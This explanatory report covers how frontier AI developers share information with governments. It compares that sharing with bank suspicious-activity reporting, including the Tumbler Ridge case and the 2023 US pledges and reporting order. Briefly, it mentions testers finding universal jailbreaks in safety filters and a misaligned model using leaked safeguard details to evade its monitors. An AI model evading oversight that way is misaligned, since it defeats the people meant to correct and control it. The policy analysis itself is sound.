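# How AI Developers Share Information with Government Oversight Bodies

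## What developers know and what governments need from them

A few companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Governments that want to regulate, test or defend against those models depend on the same companies for most of what they know. A statute may require companies to submit written reports, a company may agree to let officials test a model, or its staff may privately warn an intelligence agency. Specialists call models at or near the highest level of capability of their time frontier models, and the companies that train them developers. An oversight body is any part of government that receives information about AI development in order to watch or regulate it.

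### Why the gap exists

A developer builds a frontier model by training a large neural network on text and other data, rather than programming its abilities by hand. The developer's staff then test the model to find out what it can do. They are the first to know, and for some time they may be the only ones.

The public learned of one such discovery in December 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced, in a joint statement with OpenAI, that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public. They had already told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, traces these conversations back to the summer. He reports that the companies informed the National Security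 Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. By his account, the developers had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Outsiders had no way to find this out themselves.

Outsiders usually start to learn about a model when its developer releases it, which can be late because developers often use their best models inside the company first. Specialists call this internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the practice, predicted that the most advanced systems would all start this way. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic's staff used its Mythos model widely during the later stages of its development.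 The company estimated that a preview version gave staff an average fourfold gain in productivity. Some models may never reach customers. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources and describes staff who think their companies' strongest models are too dangerous to release.

Outsiders can learn about a released model even if its developer discloses nothing, because users complain about it, researchers test it and journalists write about it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) observes that a model in internal use produces no such signals. It may also be the riskier version. Staff often work with "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and may let these models change company code or launch training runs. The paper also describes a circular problem for regulators.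 To establish that a rule applies to a model, a regulator needs to know its computing power, abilities and uses, but the regulator cannot demand those facts until the rule applies. In nuclear power and medicine, regulators get the information first. US nuclear inspectors work inside the plants with live access to monitoring data, and drug companies submit trial protocols before testing begins.

A thief can steal an AI model, or an employee can misuse it, long before any customer sees it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), an essay from an independent testing group, therefore calls testing only before release inadequate for AI. Much of the early thinking about AI safety borrowed that approach from consumer products, where a test before sale is enough because the main danger is to the buyer.

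### The information at stake

At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024 sixteen companies promised to assess risks "before and during training", and to share with trusted actors, such as their home governments, the details they could not publish. The pledge left open what those details were. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, proposed eight items:

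- the start and end dates of a training run;
- the computing power the company expects to use;
- a description of the training data;
- the abilities the company expects, and whether they will approach a risk threshold;
- the plan for monitoring the model during training;
- the location, ownership, energy source and size of the computing cluster;
- the physical, personnel and cyber security around it;
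- the teams that will test the result, with the time and resources they will have.

Belfield argues that the burden would be slight, since a company planning so expensive a project already holds all of this.

An end date lets a testing institute keep staff free for the weeks when the model will be ready, and a cyber agency can guard the cluster while the run is under way. A description of the data also helps, because a model trained on biological sequences may have dangerous uses in biology. Belfield suggests checking a company's disclosures against scaling laws, the relationships researchers have found between computing power, dataset size and the abilities of the finished model. If the company's dates, computing power, data and expected abilities do not fit together, an official has grounds to ask questions. The check would catch carelessness better than fraud, because all four disclosures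 come from the company. These relationships also shift. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, and notes that a finished model can gain ability by running for longer on a problem.

Test results are more useful to governments than forecasts. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that developers report any evidence of dangerous abilities, such as deception, cyberattack or weapons development, so that government specialists can propose further tests or prepare a response. The cryptography findings prompted roughly this kind of response from the NSA, which publicly urged a faster move to encryption based on different mathematics and issued guidelines for companies.

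Charnock and colleagues suggest figures that an official could track over time for models in internal use. These include the share of the company's in-house computing that goes to such models, how long the models work without human steering, and the proportion of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews. A jump in the computing share would suggest that the company is automating its research, while long unsupervised runs and little review would mean that an accident could go further before anyone noticed. Charnock and colleagues also ask for details of the filters, monitors and access rules that safeguard a model. Government testers can attack these safeguards and report weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American testers non-public versions of their safety filters, and the testers found universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a filter across many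 kinds of request. The companies used the findings to strengthen the filters.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds a copy can run it. Barnett says that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or even 100,000 chips while running it takes only a few, and that nobody yet knows how to prove that every copy of a model is gone. Government help with security is therefore far more useful before a theft than after one. Belfield suggests that companies tell officials where they stand on a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. Belfield also expects companies to need support to reach the top level, which requires stricter staff vetting and tighter control of hardware.

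Kolt and colleagues also propose that developers report incidents, including deaths, damage to infrastructure and near misses. Each company sees mainly its own failures, so a government that collects reports from all of them can spot patterns and warn the others. Reports of misuse by customers serve a purpose closer to law enforcement. A developer can close the account of a customer who seeks help with a pathogen, but only the state can get a warrant and search the customer's property. Banks have long filed similar reports on customers they suspect of crime.

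### Who receives it

How much a developer will share depends on what the recipient can do with the information. Regulators can punish a company, so its lawyers have reason to check every line of a report. Testing institutes can measure what a model does if they have skilled staff and access to it. A company has less to fear from them as long as they don't pass their findings to an enforcement agency. Security and intelligence agencies can track foreign hackers, warn a power company about a weakness, or press a developer to change course, all without leaving a public record.

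Kolt and colleagues say any government recipient needs four things: the ability to keep information secure, the technical competence to understand it, the authority and resources to respond, and independence. Few bodies are likely to have all four. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test top models by attacking them, but outsiders can hardly judge the independence of an agency that works in secret. Kolt and colleagues suggest that cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies might each receive the reports in their own field. The reports would then reach people who understand them, but there is a risk that nobody would see all the information together.

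American practice in late 2026 mixes the roles of regulator and intelligence agency. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads the White House's Super Intelligence Force, but the Force addresses AI companies as a regulator would. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the Force told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

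### Five degrees of integration

Arrangements also differ in how closely they join the developer to the government. A five-step scale runs from the loosest tie to the closest:

1. Written reports: a developer sends a California state office a quarterly summary of the risks from its internal models.
2. A standing two-way channel: a company's security staff and a government cyber agency exchange warnings of attacks as they happen.
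3. Access to models for testing: a government institute checks whether a model can help build a biological weapon before customers can use it.
4. Officials on site: a government inspector works permanently inside the company, as nuclear inspectors do in power stations.
5. Joint or state-run development: government scientists and company staff train a model together, or the state runs the project itself.

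More direct access lets officials check more for themselves. Kwon and Casper point out that a regulator who receives only summaries has to trust the company's description. An inspector who understands the company's logs can check the description against them.

### Four questions about any arrangement

Two arrangements at the same step can work very differently, depending largely on whether sharing is compulsory, when it happens, whether information flows both ways, and how the law and the recipient protect it.

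Voluntary promises tend to leave developers some discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to "aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities" if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The study gave the wording half marks because of hedges such as "may" and "aim to". A legal duty removes the hedges and also binds competitors, which matters because developers are reluctant to take on business risks that their rivals don't face.

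A law can require developers to report before training, before release, at fixed intervals or after something goes wrong. Kolt and colleagues note that a report could instead be due when a model crosses a threshold of ability or risk, though such a threshold is harder to define than a date. Barnett argues for early notice because, if officials can't see into development, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before they knew it existed. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and writes for readers who want governments to keep the option of halting AI development, but early notice is just as useful to a government that only wants to patch its computers in time.

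Developers also benefit when information flows both ways. A government may know which foreign hackers are trying to steal a company's model weights, and it can pass on lessons from other companies' accidents. Kolt and colleagues propose an arrangement among developers in which only those that contribute safety information receive any. Finally, protections for developers that share information include secrecy, legal immunity, and limits on who in government may see the material and what they may use it for.

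### Why developers hold back and why secrecy worries the public

An incident report can become evidence in a lawsuit. Kolt and colleagues also warn that a duty to disclose test results may lead some developers to test less rigorously. They propose a safe harbour, a legal promise that information a company shares in a prescribed way will not expose it to liability. A broad safe harbour could also shelter a company that deserved to lose in court.

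Almost every item on Belfield's list raises concerns about trade secrets. Training dates and computing budgets would help rivals guess costs and launch plans, and good datasets are valuable in themselves. Belfield also mentions the allegation that openness about data could expose copyrighted material and give litigants evidence. Confidential reporting addresses most of the commercial concerns, but only if the government can keep the reports secret. Leaked details of safeguards or security would help attackers, and Charnock and colleagues add that a misaligned model, one pursuing goals its developer did not intend, could use them to evade its monitors. Kolt and colleagues would let developers share the most dangerous findings with some government bodies but not others.

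Antitrust law, which restricts what competitors may agree on or exchange, is a weaker reason for developers to withhold information. Belfield argues that it should not prevent a company from publishing information or giving it to a government. Problems arise when rivals exchange commercial secrets directly, but a government or another third party can act as an intermediary.

Companies may also fear that officials will use the information against them. Charnock and colleagues concede that redaction cannot remove the risk that a regulator finds a company's practices alarming, but they argue that the company benefits from discovering a problem before it leads to an accident or an enforcement case. A company competing closely with its rivals may disagree.

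Sharing information in secret troubles the public for other reasons. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approves of the cooperation overall. He also reports that the administration asked developers to pause their work on breaking encryption. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA disputes accounts of such a request. People without a security clearance cannot tell who is right, or whether officials treated one company more gently than another. The NSA also breaks codes, so it could use an unpublished weakness for its own purposes.

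Some of this secrecy is avoidable. Charnock and colleagues propose giving the public a summary of disclosures about internal models and giving regulators or trusted auditors a fuller account. Kolt and colleagues propose sharing information on risks, incidents and safeguards with both officials and independent experts, while sharing training plans and other commercially sensitive details only with government.

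## Bank reports of suspicious transactions

The reports that American banks file on their customers are probably the largest working example of the loosest tie between company and state, and they are the obvious model for an AI developer's reports to the authorities about dangerous users. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which reduced the secrecy of bank accounts, lets the Treasury demand reports from banks, casinos, brokers and other financial businesses. Since 1996 these have included the suspicious activity report, which a bank must file confidentially when it suspects a customer of crime.

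### How a bank files a report

Suppose a café owner who normally deposits $3,000 a week brings in $9,500 in cash four days in a row and asks the teller how large a deposit must be before the bank reports it. Banks must report every cash transaction above $10,000, suspicious or not, in a separate document called a currency transaction report. People with cash to hide split it into smaller sums to avoid this report, which is itself illegal.

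The federal rule, which appears in the eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, has two parts. The activity must involve at least $5,000 in total, and the bank must know, suspect or have reason to suspect one of three things:

- the money comes from crime, or the customer is hiding its origin or ownership in order to break the law;
- the customer is trying to evade the reporting rules;
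- the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or does not fit the customer, and the bank can find no reasonable explanation.

The café owner's deposits total $38,000, and the question to the teller gives the bank reason to suspect evasion. The case would be weaker without the question. Banks send their reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury's financial intelligence unit. FinCEN (2025) told banks that deposits near $10,000 do not by themselves require a report.

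The bank must file its report within 30 calendar days of first detecting the facts behind it. If it has no suspect, it may take up to 30 more days to look for one. When a laundering scheme is still under way, the bank must also telephone the police immediately. It keeps its supporting records for five years and hands them to FinCEN, the police or its regulators on request.

Neither the bank nor its staff may reveal that the report exists. If someone subpoenas the report, the bank must refuse to produce it and must tell FinCEN about the request. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), which the banking regulators also signed, explains that reports are kept secret because disclosure could alert suspects, discourage banks from reporting and endanger the people who file. The bank may still discuss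 the underlying facts. It may ask the café owner where the cash came from, or close the account and mention suspected fraud, even if a shrewd customer could infer that a report was filed.

The safe harbour protects a bank and its employees from liability to anyone for making a report or for not disclosing it. It also covers voluntary reports. A bank that fails to report has no such protection. In fiscal year 2025, FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties under the Act on TD Bank, a Californian casino and the cash carrier Brink's.

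Once filed, a report goes into a database that many agencies can search themselves. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), 464 federal, state and local bodies have access, including police forces, regulators and national security agencies. They ran about 2.5 million searches with FinCEN's tool that fiscal year, and some federal agencies ran another 61 million through direct links to the data.

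### Questions between police and banks

Banks send suspicious activity reports to the government but seldom hear what became of them. Section 314 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed after the September 2001 attacks, created two more channels for sharing information.

Under section 314(a), the government can ask many banks about the same suspect and gather information that no single bank has. An agency with credible evidence that someone is involved in terrorism or money laundering sends the name to FinCEN, which asks financial institutions across the country whether they hold accounts or transactions in that name. In fiscal 2025, 114 agencies made 1,065 such requests about 6,883 subjects. The requests went to 13,887 institutions and produced 64,259 matches, roughly nine for every subject.

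Section 314(b) lets banks that register with FinCEN share information with each other before deciding whether to report a transaction. This can help when a launderer spreads money over several banks, because each bank sees only part of the pattern. Participation is voluntary and growing. FinCEN counted about 6,100 registered institutions in fiscal 2024 and more than 7,200 in fiscal 2025. Over the same period, the number of suspicious activity reports that mentioned such an exchange rose from 48,223 to about 65,480, which is still only 1.4 percent of all such reports.

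Britain's National Crime Agency and the large banks set up the Joint Money Laundering Intelligence Taskforce in 2015 so that banks and police could work on live cases together. Investigators bring cases to meetings with vetted bank staff, who search their banks' records for the suspects and report what they find. Under the Crime and Courts Act 2013, a bank that gives the agency information for its work does not breach its duty of confidence to the customer. Other groups within the taskforce study new laundering methods and write alerts for the rest of the industry.

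The National Crime Agency says the taskforce has supported more than 950 investigations and contributed to more than 280 arrests, though some of the investigations would surely have succeeded anyway. Still, the design removes much of the guesswork from reporting, because a bank analyst who knows which network the police are after can look for it. An American compliance officer filing an ordinary report has to guess what might interest an unknown reader. The nearest American counterpart is FinCEN Exchange, a voluntary programme that brings banks and agencies together, mostly around themes such as fentanyl or Iranian oil.

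### How many reports anyone uses

FinCEN received 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives 4.1 million for the calendar year, of which banks and credit unions filed about 2.2 million. Both totals amount to more than 11,000 reports a day. The two periods overlap by nine months, so the totals probably differ because they follow different counting rules.

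Nobody knows how many suspicious activity reports help to solve a crime. In a 2020 audit covered in BuzzFeed News' *Suspicious Activity Reports Were At The Heart Of The FinCEN Files*, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the reports were underused and urged the Treasury to help police use them. MeriTalk reported that GAO later found that police agencies usually don't record whether the reports were useful, so FinCEN has no feedback to give the banks. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022), GAO also found that the Justice Department was falling short of its legal duty to supply such information. GAO (2024) added that the government lacks comprehensive data on financial crime across its agencies, which makes it hard to tell whether these efforts work.

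The partial figures seem to conflict because most measure the share of investigations linked to reports, while one measures the share of reports linked to investigations. Of the cases that criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service opened in fiscal 2025, 88.6 percent had a main subject who already appeared in at least one Bank Secrecy Act report, a category that includes routine cash reports. Only 11.7 percent of cases began with such a report. At the FBI, the share of active investigations linked to a suspicious activity or cash report ranged from 15 percent in international terrorism to 48 percent in organised drug crime. The subjects of the five FBI programmes that FinCEN lists appeared in about 20,000 suspicious activity reports that year, under half a percent of the total. The FBI is one of hundreds of users of the reports, so the share for all users combined must be higher.

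Banks cite a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks and wants lighter rules. The 19 institutions surveyed reviewed about 16 million internal alerts in 2017 and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4 percent of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. The measure does not count officers who read a report in the database without contacting the bank. A GAO figure often cited in the same debate concerns cash transaction reports. RegReport's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024) states that police looked at about 5.4 percent of the cash reports in FinCEN's portal between 2014 and 2023.

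The gap between 88.6 percent and 11.7 percent suggests that the reports are more useful for investigating known suspects than for finding new ones. An investigator who already has a name can search for it and find accounts, dates and associates, and a bigger database usually makes that search more useful. An officer looking for an unknown criminal has to pick the right report out of millions.

### The crying-wolf problem

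*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, by the economist Előd Takáts (2006), formally models how that second use fails. The model has a single transaction, which is money laundering with probability α. The bank can pay a cost *m* to examine it and receive a signal, high or low, that is right with probability δ. The bank then decides whether to file a report at cost *c*. The government sees only whether a report arrived, not the signal, because a short form does not convey everything the bank knows. It then decides how hard to investigate. If it uncovers laundering that the bank did not report, the bank pays a fine *F*, but there is no fine for a needless report.

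Suppose, for illustration, that the prior probability of laundering (α) is 10 percent and the bank's signal is correct 90 percent of the time (δ). By Bayes' rule, the probability of laundering after a high signal is αδ / (αδ + (1−α)(1−δ)) = 0.09 / 0.18, or 50 percent. After a low signal it is 0.01 / 0.82, about 1.2 percent. If the bank reports only high signals, each reported transaction has a 50 percent chance of being laundering. If it reports every transaction, that chance is 10 percent, which the government could have assumed without the bank.

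A bank with a low signal compares the cost of filing a report with the fine it can expect for staying silent. The expected fine is the 1.2 percent chance of laundering, times the chance that the government would uncover it, times the fine, *F*. With a 2 percent chance of discovery and a filing cost of $100, the two amounts are equal when the fine is $410,000. Above that, it is cheaper to report everything. If examining a transaction costs $50, a fine below about $38,000 is too small to make examination worthwhile. Between those limits, the bank examines every transaction and reports only the suspicious ones. In the model, when the fine is above the upper limit, the government prosecutes no more laundering than it would if banks reported nothing, and everyone also bears the cost of the paperwork.

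Suppose an agency can investigate 100 reports a month and chooses them at random. If banks file 200 reports containing 40 real cases, the agency finds 20 of them on average. If fear of fines leads the banks to file 2,000 reports containing 50 real cases, it finds only 2.5. It would need to investigate 800 reports to find as many as before.

In practice, agencies don't choose reports at random, and sorting them first can reverse the result. If software narrowed the 2,000 reports to 200 that included 45 of the real cases, investigating 100 of those at random would find 22.5 real cases on average. The damage from over-reporting depends on how well the recipient can sort reports, so a regulator that demands more of them without paying for analysts may learn less.

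Takáts suggests lower fines, a fine-free period for banks that report well, and a fee for each report. The government could return the fees to the industry, leaving only their effect on incentives. He also finds that fines should fall as the crime becomes more harmful, although legislators generally raise them. The government will investigate more harmful crimes more intensively, which already raises the risk to a bank that doesn't report, and adding a higher fine pushes the bank into reporting everything.

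His evidence from the United States is consistent with the model but does not prove it. FinCEN's fines for failures to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Filings by banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 44,500 a year after 2001. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. FinCEN complained in 2005 that banks were filing defensively, whether or not they found the conduct suspicious. But a few national totals are not enough to separate the effect of fines from the effects of other changes in American law enforcement after September 2001.

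Better data from Italy show a different result. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) used confidential records from the Italian authorities to track how banks' reporting changed after on-site inspections. Inspections led banks to file more reports, and the increase was not confined to low-quality ones. The two findings are compatible, since Takáts's model also has a range in which more pressure brings better information. Italian banks may have been reporting too little before the inspections.

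### Attempts to cut the volume

American regulators have begun to accept the complaint about the volume of reports. In October 2025, as part of an effort to "de-prioritize low-value activity", FinCEN (2025) published guidance confirming that banks do not have to record why they decided against filing a report, or run a separate review of every customer they have already reported. Many banks had come to treat both steps as compulsory.

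Congress is considering raising the dollar thresholds for these reports. The Senate Banking Committee (2025) notes that the thresholds have never changed, so inflation brings transactions of less and less real value under the rule. ABA Banking Journal (2025) describes matching Senate and House bills that would raise the threshold for suspicious activity reports from $5,000 to $10,000 and the threshold for cash reports from $10,000 to $30,000.

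An April 2026 proposal comes closest to Takáts's advice. If a bank's programme were properly designed, regulators could bring certain actions against the bank only for the most serious failures in running it, and they would have to consult FinCEN first (FinCEN, 2026). JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* quotes the draft's admission that "it is not possible" for a bank to catch every illicit transaction. The Federal Reserve proposed similar terms in July. A bank that could make an honest mistake without risking a large penalty would have less reason to report everything. Deliberate violations still bring large fines. In August, FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million, a record for a broker-dealer, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

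### Reporting chatbot users to the police

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, shot and killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed an educational assistant and five pupils aged 12 and 13 at her former school, and took her own life. In June 2025, OpenAI's safety team had flagged her ChatGPT conversations about gun violence, but the company had not alerted the police. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian, describes the lawsuit the province filed in San Francisco in September. The province alleges that safety staff recommended calling the police and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders overruled them. It wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

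Who made the decision is in dispute. Other lawsuits, covered earlier that month in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), blame OpenAI's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane. OpenAI denies those claims. *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that Altman has apologised publicly and that the company promised reforms, which the province says never came.

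A bank must report when it has "reason to suspect" a crime. OpenAI's own threshold was much higher. In August 2025, it wrote that it might refer a case to police if human reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. If OpenAI had been under a duty similar to the banks' and the flagged conversations had met that standard, officials would have received a report within the 60-day limit, by the end of August 2025, more than five months before the attack. Senior executives would have had less freedom to weigh the company's image against a warning, and police could have asked for the underlying records. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* that British Columbia's attorney general could not get the conversations from the company even after the shooting.

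It is harder to say whether the police would have recognised the danger, because this kind of report has to warn them before an attack happens. A chatbot might have 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning an attack. A filter that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in every thousand other users would produce about 100,000 false alarms, or more than 1,100 for each attacker it catches. Human reviewers can discard most of these, but people often use violent language when they write fiction, play games or are in a bad mood, and a chat contains no evidence as firm as a sum of money. Mistakes can also do more harm than in bank reporting, because a needless warning of violence may send armed officers to someone's door, while a needless bank report usually sits unread in a database.

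The lawsuits could make over-reporting worse. If courts award large damages for failing to report and none for reporting mistakenly, developers will face the same incentives as Takáts's bank and will probably pass on far weaker suspicions. A safe harbour like the one for banks would not help, and might encourage more reports, because it protects a company from liability to the people it reports, even mistakenly. A penalty for careless reporting, or a requirement that trained staff review each case, would help limit over-reporting.

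A developer also has no equivalent of FinCEN to report to. Banks send their reports to one national unit, which exchanges information with foreign counterparts through the Egmont Group, a network of 182 such units. A Californian company worried about a teenager in a remote Canadian town has to find the right police force and convince it that the matter is urgent. A central unit for AI reports could hire people who know how to read them, and could notice when a user banned by one company turns up at another, as banks can under section 314(b). It would also hold a secret archive of what people had confided to AI systems, and chat records reveal far more than payments do. Judge and Kashyap (2024) observe that the anti-money-laundering regime can already intrude on civil liberties in ways that often go unseen, and that public debate about it is extremely limited.

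### Reports on the company itself

Even a well-run system of this kind would not give a government most of the information it needs about AI. Banks report on their customers, but AI oversight also needs reports on the developer's own models, safeguards and security. A bank usually loses little by disclosing a money launderer's secrets, whereas a developer reporting on its own model would be disclosing its own. The banks' safe harbour was also never meant to cover reports of their own wrongdoing.

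Banking regulators place examiners inside the largest banks rather than relying on suspicious activity reports to learn how a bank behaves. Lawmakers have begun to require AI developers to report their own incidents by fixed deadlines. When a company does not want to disclose something, officials often learn it from someone else. In July 2026 Swedbank agreed to pay New York's financial regulator $50 million for withholding information about its dealings with the law firm at the centre of the Panama Papers, after an investigation that began with a leak to journalists. FinCEN has run a whistleblower programme since 2021 and evaluated 198 new tips and referrals in fiscal 2025. In the Tumbler Ridge case, insiders who spoke to the Wall Street Journal alleged that OpenAI's leaders had overruled the company's safety staff.

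## The US pledges and reporting order of 2023

In 2023 the US government began asking AI developers to report on their own products. It first asked for pledges and then issued a reporting order. The pledges are formally still in effect, but the order lasted less than fifteen months.

### The July 2023 pledges

The White House announced eight voluntary commitments in July 2023. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first, eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed a year later. In the second commitment, the companies agreed to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about safety risks, dangerous or emergent capabilities, and attempts to get around safeguards. The three-page text specified no recipient or deadline, and the White House set up no way to check compliance.

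In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check whether 16 companies had kept their commitments, using documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from a phrase in the original text. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6 percent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. On average, the companies met 53 percent of the indicators, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent.

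The companies averaged 12.5 percent on sharing information with government, one of the lowest scores. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point, because they had signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of CAISI, test their models directly. All 16 companies belonged to the institute's consortium, but the researchers found no evidence that members gave officials non-public information through it. Nine of the 16 shared information with other companies. Meta argued that it had met the commitment by publishing material about its models' abilities and limits. The researchers gave no credit for this, since a promise to share information with governments means little if publishing it is enough.

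The 12.5 percent is a minimum, because a company that briefed officials in confidence and never mentioned it would score zero. The companies had not promised to publicise such briefings. The researchers also could not count the answers that developers gave to a compulsory, confidential government survey in early 2024.

### A reporting duty under the Defense Production Act

That survey came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law that gives the president broad power to direct private industry for national defence. Section 4.2, printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten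 security or public health. Until Commerce wrote its own technical definition, the duty applied to:

- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, meaning individual calculations such as an addition or a multiplication;
- any model trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10^23 operations, a thousand times fewer;
- any computing cluster in a single data centre with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second and networking above 100 gigabits per second.

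A cluster running at that capacity would complete 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days. Real clusters fall well short of their theoretical maximum, and at 40 percent of it the same run would take about a month. The third threshold therefore covered clusters that could train a reportable model within weeks.

Developers had to report their current and planned training, who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected the training and the weights. They also had to report the safeguards they had added and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model or try to misuse it. Until the government issued testing guidance, these results had to include any tests of whether a model could help make biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or copy itself. Owners of large computing clusters had to report each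 cluster's location and computing power.

Kolt and colleagues pointed out that the order did not specify exactly what the reports should contain or what form they should take. On January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline, Commerce sent its survey to the companies it had identified. That September, its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent system of quarterly reports (Federal Register, 2024).

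A company that planned in April to start a training run above 10^26 operations in September would have had to email the bureau by April 15, because each quarterly notice covered the next six months. The bureau would have replied with questions on the order's topics. The company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and 7 days to clarify anything still unclear. By early summer, officials could have known how the company meant to secure the run. A company with nothing further to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop sending notices.

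Because training triggered the duty, the rule would also have covered models that a company kept for internal use. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies crossed the thresholds at the time, and that reporting would take all companies a total of 5,000 hours a year. It could therefore expect at most 60 notices a year, while FinCEN receives millions of suspicious activity reports. The Act barred officials from publishing companies' answers unless the president decided that secrecy would harm national defence.

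The bureau would still have depended on what companies wrote. The Act allows the government to inspect premises and take sworn testimony, but the proposal included only written questions and answers.

### The legal objection

Opponents thought the president should not have used the Defense Production Act at all. Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024) quoted Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican: "There's not a national emergency" on AI. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, also criticised the use of a Cold War law to impose testing and reporting duties. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* called the order a violation of developers' privacy and property rights, and argued that nobody had yet shown AI to be vital to national defence. If the Act can support permanent oversight of commercial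 software, it could probably be applied to almost any important industry.

Defenders replied that the Act contains different powers. According to Lawfare, a legal analysis site, Congress designed the core powers of compulsion for steel mills and tank factories, but Biden used Title VII, which covers information gathering. Its Section 705 lets the president demand reports for purposes that include "industry studies assessing the capabilities of the United States industrial base". The section does not require an emergency, so Rounds's objection does not apply to it. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), Under Secretary Alan Estevez stressed that the bureau had long surveyed defence industries in this way.

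Commerce also had to connect its questions to defence. It argued that makers of aircraft, sensors and security software already build AI into their products and will need the most capable models to keep up with foreign rivals. Commerce said the government therefore had to know which models exist, whether they are reliable enough for military use and whether an enemy could tamper with them. It said the government must also prepare the defence industry for adversaries who use such models, and it used this last point to justify asking about biological weapons.

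This works well for a survey but is a less convincing basis for permanent reports on whether a model can copy itself. Such reports have more to do with public safety than with military supply, although the Act's definition of national defence does include homeland security. The National Taxpayers Union's doubt about AI's importance to defence looks weaker now that the NSA examines unreleased models. No court ever ruled on whether the Act authorised the reporting duty. LawAI, a legal research institute, read the public comments on the proposal, concluded that a lawsuit was unlikely, and expected the duty to last unless the next administration scrapped it.

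### Repeal

President Trump revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025, his first day in office, through Executive Order 14148, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records. The reporting system never got beyond its one compulsory survey, and Commerce never completed its rule. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in an online collection of AI laws and policies, still described the rule as a proposal in November 2024.

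An older executive order had already delegated the president's survey authority under the Defense Production Act to the Commerce Department, so the power to require reports did not depend on Biden's order. A later government could question developers again without new legislation, as long as Congress keeps the Act in force. According to Lawfare, the most recent extension ran to September 2026. An executive order of June 2026 revived some of the 2023 order's tasks but relies on voluntary cooperation.

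Nobody revoked the July 2023 pledges. The companies had said they would follow them until regulation on the same issues came into force.

### What researchers proposed

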